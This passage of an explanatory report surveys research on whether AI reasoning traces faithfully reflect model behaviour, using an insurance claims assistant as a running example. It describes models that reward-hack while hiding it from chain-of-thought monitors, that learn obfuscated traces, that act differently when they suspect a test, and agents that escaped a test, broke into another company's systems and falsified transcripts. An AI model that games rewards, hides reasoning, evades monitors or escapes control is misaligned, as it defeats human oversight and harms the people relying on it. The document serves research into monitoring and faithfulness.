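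AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in both *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). This is the vendor's own figure, and a maximum. The 2025 announcement specifies accuracy "at detecting correct responses", but an insurer most needs to know how many *incorrect* responses pass. The insurer should measure this on its own policy, using tests that include deliberately wrong answers.

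The system must also translate each response correctly. If the assistant writes that "the pipe gave way", the system must classify this as sudden damage, wear or neither. Reviewing the policy in advance cannot settle which is correct.

### What a passed check guarantees

If the premises are true and the formulas mean what the sentences mean, then a conclusion that passes the solver's test is true. This guarantee doesn't weaken as the trace gets longer, as a learned checker's reliability can, and an attacker can't get around it with persuasive wording. According to Feng and colleagues, VeriCoT can prove that the translated reasoning follows from the premises it found, but cannot guarantee that the premises or the original reasoning are correct.

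*Position* (2026) argues that symbolic checkers are still valuable when a language model does the translation, because a sound program still decides what to accept. Its evidence is a system that solved 95% of a set of mathematical problems, with Lean certifying every accepted step. But those problems were already in formal language, so the result is little evidence about insurance policies, which are written in ordinary language. The argument is stronger where people can inspect the translation. They can question "Wear did not cause the damage" much more easily when it appears in a short list of premises than when it is an unstated assumption in a long trace.

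The guarantee also doesn't cover the letter to the customer if a language model writes it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, found that planted text could make a model report the opposite of what the solver had verified. The insurer can prevent this by having ordinary software insert the decision into the letter.

A passed check doesn't show why the model gave its answer, either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests that a model may work along several internal pathways while its trace describes only one. Every step of the assistant's derivation of £3,700 for the kitchen floor would pass, even though the figure came from a colleague's note. If the note had suggested £2,900, the solver should have rejected the deduction for wear and tear, unless the policy allowed one. A solver can therefore limit the answers a hidden influence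 can produce, even though it can't detect the influence.

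## Training experiments that reward or penalise the reasoning text

A monitor or a solver has to work with whatever trace the model writes, but developers can try to change the traces through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may depend on the answer, the trace or both.

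### Penalising statements of intent

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks. The model sometimes cheated, earning the reward without solving the task, and often wrote in its trace that it was doing so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example of such a statement. A monitor can easily catch these statements. When the OpenAI researchers also used the monitor in training, taking away reward whenever it flagged a trace, the statements became rarer, but much of the cheating continued and the monitor could no longer detect it.

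The incentive is simple to work out. Let $T$ be 1 if an attempt passes the tests and 0 if it fails, let $M$ be 1 if the monitor objects to the trace, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the penalty. The reward is

$$R = T - \lambda M$$

Suppose that honest attempts pass 30% of the time, cheating passes 90% of the time, and the penalty for mentioning the cheating in the trace is 0.5. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average, cheating with a mention earns 0.4, and cheating without one earns 0.9. Raising the penalty to 0.8 reduces the reward for cheating with a mention to 0.1, less than for honest work, but cheating without one still earns 0.9. If a few attempts happen to cheat without mentioning it, they score highest and training makes them more common, even if the model never planned to deceive.

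Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, recreated the problem on a smaller scale. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible tests on short Python problems while evading a monitor, then picked a version that often failed hidden tests without its trace giving this away. A monitor that read only the traces caught 1.4% of the cheating and flagged 2.9% of the other solutions, so an alarm was actually a slight sign of honest work. (The researchers chose this version because it was so hard to monitor, so 1.4% is a bad case and not a typical one.)

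### Training that never looks at the trace

The OpenAI researchers proposed that any monitor used in training should see only the model's outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that this doesn't fully protect the traces, for two reasons.

Suppose the insurer trains its assistant with a penalty for letters that mention a customer's postcode. The assistant may also learn to leave postcodes out of its traces, because the same network writes both. The letter also continues from the trace, so a trace that never mentions the postcode is less likely to lead to a letter that does. Such traces are penalised less on average, so training reinforces them. Both effects can remove the postcode from the trace while the assistant still uses it.

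Drori and colleagues tested this on three tasks, penalising only the output in each. In one, a small Qwen model could reliably find the answer only by reading it from the program that checked its work, and it lost reward if its output mentioned that program. The model kept submitting the right answer, but its reasoning traces mentioned the program less often. In another task, a hint was the only guide to the right answer, and the model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less.

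The third task, factoring the derivative of a polynomial, is weaker evidence. Training penalised writing out the expanded derivative, and it disappeared from these traces too. But the prompt included examples of a method that doesn't need the expanded form. If the model switched to that method, its traces could omit the expanded derivative and still accurately describe how it solved the problem.

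The researchers tried two remedies. One uses separate models for the trace and the output, so that habits can't carry over from one to the other. The other changes the training update so that it no longer reinforces a trace for leading to a safe-looking output. Together, the remedies solved the problem on the first task and mostly solved it on the polynomial task. On the hint task, they kept the traces informative, but the training reward fell almost to zero.

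Rewarding only correct answers can also make reasoning harder to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics. Its solutions became longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains.

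### When ordinary reinforcement learning helps

Other researchers had noticed that traces often become easier to monitor early in such training, although nobody rewards this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, looked for the conditions under which it happens. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and four billion parameters, on different kinds of task, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They then tested the models mainly with hints in the question, and scored how well a monitor could tell from the trace whether the hint had changed the answer:

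$$\text{score} = \text{share of influenced answers caught} \times \text{share of other answers cleared}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. Averaged over the two models, the scores changed as follows:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds of task | 0.15 | 0.09 |
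| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each is the best result from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to look like an improvement. This matters most for science, where the gain is small. Training the larger model on science made its traces clearly harder to monitor on programming questions.

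Varied training data made models easier to monitor, and so did tasks that require following precise instructions. Adding a final stage of instruction-following to a four-billion-parameter model already trained on the other subjects raised its best score from 0.54 to 0.64. But among models without this training, those that followed instructions better were not consistently easier to monitor.

Hard training problems helped least. After 400 steps on mathematics, the smaller model averaged 0.39 when the problems were easy for it, 0.36 when they were mixed and 0.21 when they were hard. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model rarely solves hard problems, so it gets too little reward to settle into consistent ways of reasoning. Letting the model write longer responses during training lowered the average from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192, although the longer limit gave slightly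 better answers.

It isn't clear that these gains show more faithful reasoning. As the scores rose, the models' attention while answering shifted toward the question and, if anything, away from the trace. Because the test works by changing the question, Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the trace looks faithful but doesn't cause the answer. So they also swapped the conclusion at the end of a trace to see whether the answer followed. The two tests mostly agreed for the larger model, but for the smaller one agreement varied a good deal outside mathematics.

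### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues scored explanations by how well they helped an observer predict a model's answers to similar questions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the same idea as a reward. The main version of their training goes like this:

1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion of the answer.
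2. The model answers the question with the cue and without it.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer from the version with the cue, and predicts the answer without it. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
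5. Training makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds.

In one example, the user has eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and says she doesn't think this was wrong. Before training, the model agreed with her. In its trace, it noted her opinion but defended the answer on moral grounds, without admitting that her opinion had influenced it. After training, it first argued in the trace that she had been inconsiderate, then said it would "align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. An insurance assistant trained like this might still take the £3,700 figure from the colleague's note, but a reader would be able to see that in its trace.

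Training raised the share of influenced answers that a monitor caught from 12% to 87% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Hase and Potts combine these two rates much as Xiong and colleagues do, but take the square root. By that measure, gpt-oss-120b improved by at least 31 points on all four main datasets. A monitor that saw only the answers did about as well before training as after, so the improvement came from the traces. The training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

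Asking a model for faithful traces worked much less well than training it to produce them. With the best of several prompts, a large Qwen model scored 25 points lower than the trained version. Having the model rewrite its traces during training also worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which relies on the model producing good ones by chance. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On kinds of cue absent from training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%.

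The method was much weaker outside this setting. When the second question was a more general variation, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from more predictable answers, not better traces. Training on cues also didn't carry over to these general variations. For cues against an answer, the monitor's score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. An assistant might therefore learn to mention a note suggesting £3,700 but still leave out one warning against paying £4,200.

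### Rewarding traces that carry information

Hase and Potts have to choose which influences to test. Anwar and colleagues try to avoid this by rewarding any trace that makes the model's output easier to predict. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces, each followed by an output. The reward for a trace $z_i$ compares how probable its own output $o_i$ is after that trace with how probable the same output is, on average, after all $n$ traces:

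$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. If a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.45 on average, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the output is equally probable after every trace, the reward is zero.

A model could earn this reward by writing in a code that only it understands. The method therefore penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, so that words keep roughly their earlier meaning. It also concentrates on the least informative traces, because a good average could hide a few very poor ones.

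For the Qwen model that had learned to cheat unnoticed, this training raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of the other solutions. Rewarding longer traces instead raised the share caught only to 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. Without the penalty against new meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other solutions. The full method is more useful, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating.

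The same training can partly repair traces that developers have shortened to save money. Two hundred steps of training for brevity lowered the score of gpt-oss-120b's traces from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale for completeness and readability. Anwar and colleagues recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

An important weakness of this reward for the insurer is that it may not encourage the assistant to mention the colleague's note. The reward measures how much the trace helps predict the answer beyond what the prompt already does, and the note is part of the prompt. If the note leads the assistant to £3,700 every time, whatever it writes in its trace, then every trace predicts the answer equally well and gets no reward, including one that mentions the note.

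### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

An insurer may care less about how the assistant reached £3,700 than about whether a claims handler can confirm it. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check, after finding that rewarding only correct answers made its solutions harder to follow. They prompted the model to play two roles: a "helpful" prover, which writes correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, will accept, and a "sneaky" prover, which writes wrong solutions that the verifier will also accept. The verifier learns to tell them apart. In each round, a new verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler mistakes.

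Kirchner and colleagues aim for completeness, meaning that the helpful prover is always right and convincing, and soundness, meaning that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong answer accepted. Soundness is a security property because it must hold against an opponent. In practice, the researchers could show only that successive verifiers took longer to fool.

The results carried over to people. As training went on, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The finding about the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers say may have been flawed. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

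The model's solutions were clearer but less accurate, a trade-off Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the earlier model got about 60% correct, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. They avoid the tax by using two models. The solver works out the problem in whatever way works best, and the translator rewrites its solution for the verifier without changing the answer. In their test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator's versions 56.9%, while a model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%.

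The 22.3% may overstate the tax because Kim and Lee did not let that model reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could be another main cause. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same answer as the solver's solution. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of faithfulness for traces, since the translator may reach that answer by an argument the solver never used. For a mathematics problem this hardly matters, because a sound proof establishes the answer whether or not the solver used it. For the kitchen claim, the method could produce a very clear derivation of £3,700 that a handler could check in a minute, but the note would still be missing.

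### Faithful text or text that passes the test

There are good reasons to distrust all rewards of this kind. Baker and colleagues' model learned to satisfy a monitor while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding short, tidy or inoffensive traces might likewise make them less accurate. However, they also think that supervising reasoning could make it safer, and that an unconditional ban might rule out useful methods. Anwar and colleagues say that earlier attempts to reward traces for making a monitor more accurate brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

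But some of these rewards are easier to satisfy than others. A model could avoid OpenAI's penalty by omission alone. Under Hase and Potts's reward, omitting a decisive cue from the trace usually leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, which lowers the reward. Citing the cue every time also lowers the reward, because the cue often has no effect. The low rate of false alarms suggests that the model learned to detect when a cue had changed its answer. For cues like those in training, then, the traces probably became more accurate and not just more candid in tone.

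However, the poor results on cues against an answer suggest that the model learned to report one family of influences, not to be open in general. It also had no incentive to hide an influence, since reporting it did not lower the model's reward. Hase and Potts did not combine their reward with one for correct answers. A harder test would reward the model for using a forbidden cue and then check whether it still reported doing so. Anwar and colleagues came closer to this by starting with a model that had learned to evade a monitor, and their recovery was only partial. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its traces, and argue only that leaving the monitor out of training gives the model no particular monitor to evade.

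Any such training also makes later tests of the trained behaviour less informative. If a provider has trained its model to mention hints, a high admission rate in a hint experiment is much weaker evidence for the insurer than it would have been without that training. The provider would need to keep some kinds of influence out of training and test on those.

### What developers do

Anwar and colleagues describe protecting reasoning traces from direct training pressure as current practice, and propose their own method as an extra stage after it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both graded traces in recent models, and both regard doing so as a mistake.

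Anthropic's lapses, listed in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, are the larger ones on record. A technical error exposed reasoning traces to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. For the older Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided whether to avoid exposing reasoning to the reward function.

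Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that inspecting 100 random samples of the graders' input would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that all 100 are clean is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error.

That article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such grading, ran it on past training, and found that its graders had seen traces too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that this probably did no substantial harm, because access to the trace had no measurable effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

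Redwood Research assessed this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed, but was less sure about rare statements. If the model revealed a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised it only then, the model might learn to stop revealing it without any change in average scores. Those penalties would affect about 1 in 67,000 of all attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher because of a multiplication error.) Redwood Research argues that training is now so large that even a tiny fraction of it could exceed the amounts in most published experiments. The corrected figure weakens that argument somewhat but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI has not published the scale of its training.

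The reviewers estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading had taught the models to suppress such statements. They thought traces were plausibly affected more by training on text from earlier models and by the spillover from outputs that Drori and colleagues demonstrated. An insurer should therefore ask its provider about these influences as well as whether it grades traces. Drori and colleagues made models' traces less informative without grading any, so a provider of those models could truthfully have promised that it didn't grade traces.

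## Comparing the trace with the model's internal activity

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round the result down, a calculation it could not do. In the prompt, the user said they had got 4 and wanted the work checked. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 was 4, and confirmed the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

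A hint experiment could show that the suggested answer of 4 changed the model's answer, but not how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced the cosine value of 0.8 back through the network to the suggestion. The model had apparently worked out which cosine would give 4, then written it down as the first step of an ordinary calculation. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that when nobody suggested an answer, the model described using a calculator although it had guessed.

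Working backwards can be useful. A reader of Anthropic's forum post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compared the case to the way Claude writes rhyming verse, picking the last word of a line and then writing towards it. In a calculation, though, working backwards produces steps that support whatever number came first. The insurance assistant may have worked backwards from the colleague's note, finding a deduction for wear and tear whenever the note suggested £2,900.

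### Attribution graphs and interventions

An attribution graph maps how a model got from one prompt to one piece of output. Activations are hard to read directly, because each number helps to represent many things at once. Anthropic's researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite them as features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, such as the number 4. They then build the graph in four steps:

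1. They run the prompt and record which features are active at each token and layer.
2. They calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.
3. They discard the weak links and group similar features by hand.
4. They look for paths that lead from the prompt to the output.

If $a_s$ is the activity of feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect that one unit of it has on feature $t$, the contribution in the second step is

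$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

In the cosine problem, the important path ran from the user's 4 to the 0.8.

The second network only approximates the original model, so the graph is a hypothesis. The researchers test it by activating, suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. If suppressing the features for the user's suggested 4 removes the 0.8, the suggestion helped cause it.

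Anthropic says that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model, and that a prompt of a few dozen words can take hours to analyse. An insurer could perhaps justify that much work for one disputed settlement, but not for every claim. The cosine case shows that a model can invent steps to fit an answer, but not how often models do so.

### Answers that a probe can read early

Probes are much cheaper. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. In its basic form, it multiplies each activation in a list $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

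$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out whether models settle on an answer before their traces reveal it. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that need several steps. At successive points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

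- A probe read the activations up to that point. Probes that looked at a single token did little better than guessing, so the researchers used a version that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily.
- The researchers cut off the trace and made the model answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and either named the answer it had reached or said that it had not reached one.

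On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the start, long before the monitor was. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning of this kind "performative". They measured it by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace. A difference near zero means that more text helped both methods about equally:

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
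|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, this is good evidence that traces contain more real reasoning when a task is hard. The paper describes reasoning on GPQA-Diamond as genuine in general, but for GPT-OSS the difference there was still about half as large as on the easier test. Difficulty also depends on the model. At the start of the trace, the probes read the final answer less accurately in versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters than in the full-sized model.

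The probe and the forced answer always had to choose an option, while the monitor could decline until the trace reached a conclusion, so some of the early gap reflects the monitor's instructions. Being able to predict the final answer also doesn't prove that the model has settled on it. On a question about Python, the probe predicted with 90% confidence that R1 would choose an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and both its trace and the probe's prediction changed.

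R1's behaviour on a history question looks more like theatre. The probe predicted the answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether moments of apparent doubt are genuine. Their abstract states that backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but their counts show a weaker association. In R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, such moments made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. The timing was also inconsistent, as R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before one.

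A developer could use such a probe to save money by stopping the model once the probe's confidence is high enough. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence cut R1's token use by 68% and kept 97% of its accuracy. This would be risky for the insurer, because the assistant might stop at £3,700 before reaching the plumber's remark that the joint "had been weeping for a while", and the auditor would have less reasoning to read.

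Even a very early prediction of £3,700 would not show that the assistant had relied on the colleague's note, because the assistant could have applied the policy correctly within its first few passes. To tell which had happened, the insurer would have to remove the note and see whether the probe's early prediction changed.

### Altering a step and measuring the effect

Changing a written step is another way to test whether it matters. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces off after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If further sentences no longer change the answer, it was probably already determined when the model wrote them. The paper warns that reasoning written after that point can still be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the answer may still be unfaithful.

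Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the model's confidence as well as its answer. They used 100 traces for each of three tasks: matching brackets, logic puzzles about invented creatures, and school word problems. They corrupted one step, for instance by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and deleted everything after it. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model scores the right answer above the best wrong one. The measure is the percentage of that margin that the model loses:

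$$\text{loss} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. If it rises to 6, the loss is −50%, so the model was more confident with the damaged trace. (The researchers first divide both margins by a constant meant to make different models comparable, but it cancels out in this formula.)

The table gives the average loss, followed by the step at which corruption did the most damage:

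| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, 12 steps | 3.0%, step 11 | 9.5%, step 11 | 12.5%, step 9 |
| Logic puzzles, 16 steps | 20.6%, step 16 | 84.3%, step 16 | −52.5%, step 11 |
| Word problems, 8 steps | 96.7%, step 6 | 96.1%, step 5 | 61.5%, step 6 |

Gemma answered 99% of the logic puzzles correctly, and damaging the trace made it more confident. Ye and colleagues conclude that it already had the answer and that the trace was a distraction. That may be right, but the damaged traces were also shorter, so removing text could have made Gemma more confident whether or not the remaining text contained an error. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that if damaging a step has little effect, either the step did not matter or the earlier steps were already enough.

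The paper's main claim is that steps lose their influence beyond a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through a trace. But in its results, the most damaging step came between 63% and 100% of the way through, and only three of the nine results fall within the claimed range. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on the logic puzzles, the most damaging step was the last one, so no later steps could lose influence.

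The models could also write only 10 to 30 tokens in these tests, far too few for a full trace, so they appear to have answered from prepared traces. The results are therefore weak evidence of how reasoning models treat traces they write themselves. An insurer that hosts its own model could test this more directly by changing the £500 excess to £50 partway through a real trace and checking whether the settlement changes.

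Ye and colleagues found that a probe could predict the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, even though Gemma got none of the bracket problems right. A probe can therefore find information in a model's activations that the model does not turn into correct answers.

### Probes that do no better than word lists

Li and colleagues, whose jury of models graded security analyses poorly, also trained probes on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's activations as it reread 200 of those analyses. The probes predicted whether an analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data through the program, or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. They scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5.

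A classifier that saw only which words appeared in the same text did about as well as the probes, so these scores are weak evidence that the analyses reflect what happens inside the model. The activations came from a model that was reading the analysis, so they would contain its content even if that content had played no part in the original verdict. The probes' advantage over the word-based classifier was also no greater on the model's own text than on analyses by a different model. In 170 of the 200 cases, the text came from after the reasoning block, so the results mostly concern the final explanation, not the trace.

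*Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* lists this as a general weakness of probes, which detect correlations and not causes. To look for a cause, Li and colleagues intervened. A probe's weights define a direction $v$ in the space of activations, here scaled to length 1. The researchers replaced the model's position along that direction with its average $\bar{c}$ and left everything else alone:

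$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + \bar{c}\,v$$

They did this while the model read the code and while it wrote a new analysis. Using the direction for identifying a vulnerability changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Software could compare the verdicts in only 36 of those cases, and it is not known how many of the other 23 changed. Five random directions each changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so a large part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The model had originally identified a vulnerability in 27 of its analyses, and with the vulnerability direction it no longer did so in 13 of them.

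The p-values for these two results were 0.051 and 0.034, before any correction for multiple tests. This is modest evidence that the direction affects the analysis, but it is more relevant to faithfulness than the probes' high scores.

### A search for the mechanism behind a hint

Li and colleagues' second study examined the professor hint. On one history question, the model correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II reflected pilgrimages to religious centres. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured the reconstruction of trade routes, the model switched to that answer. It switched from the correct answer to the professor's wrong one on 48 of 398 questions.

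The researchers then looked for the place in the network where the professor's opinion took effect. They used activation patching, which copies activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. If $m$ is now the margin between the correct answer and the hinted one, the share of the original margin that a patch restores is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

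Suppose the margin is 3 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the patch. The patch has restored 3 of the 5 points lost, so $R$ is 0.6. A patch at the right place should restore more in cases where the hint changed the answer than in similar cases where it did not.

Seven tests failed to find such a place. A scan of six layers and 24 token positions found a promising group of sites, but their advantage disappeared when the researchers patched them together, and again when they tested selected sites on new cases. In a search of 144 combinations, some will look good by chance, so the follow-up tests were essential.

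The model may still have a mechanism for deferring to professors. It may be spread across the network, or these tests may have been too crude to find it. Li and colleagues also limited $R$ to the range from 0 to 1, which hides differences between strong patches and makes negative results harder to interpret. But the study does show that noticing an influence is much easier than explaining it, since the final answers alone were enough to pick out the changed cases.

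### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what someone has trained it to detect. The insurer could train one to detect postcodes, but that probe would miss an influence nobody had thought of. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language instead.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work together. The first, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a written description. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the error, which in simplified form is

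$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

An activation is hard to reconstruct accurately from a description that leaves out most of what it contained. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A trace monitor could not have detected this from the text. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

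That confirmation matters because the training does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions. It does not penalise a false sentence if the reconstructor can work from the rest of the description. The two copies could also develop a private code, like the program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts it again on reading. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so an auditor who relies on it also has to question the text it writes.

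These descriptions can also reveal personal traits that the model has inferred from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. An insurer that kept the descriptions for its auditors might therefore store private facts about the homeowner that are not in the trace.

Activation Oracles, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025, are models that answer questions about activations, so an auditor could ask about the postcode directly. The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model represents partway through a pass. To do this, it estimates how small changes in the activations at one layer would affect later ones, and averages these estimates over many positions in text. Some positions give very noisy estimates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the results by sorting activations into clusters and mostly discarding the bad ones. They ask readers to treat the work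 as preliminary.

### Use in monitoring

Text records are less reliable when a model has a reason to alter them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had researched how to falsify them. The investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and could not rule out having missed better ones.

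Henry argues for reading activations as well as the trace, because activations do not depend on what the agents chose to write. His best example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did not misbehave in any of 100 tempting scenarios, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed directions in its activations linked to that suspicion, the model voiced it less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Suppressing random directions had neither effect. The original absence of misbehaviour therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test. Even so, the highest rate was no higher than the previous model's, which was about 11%.

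Anthropic now builds monitors for its production models on tools that translate activations into text, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety now or within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

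The caution is justified, because activations can mislead a monitor too. Henry cites experiments in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A dishonest claimant has neither, but a supplier who trained the insurer's model might have both. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

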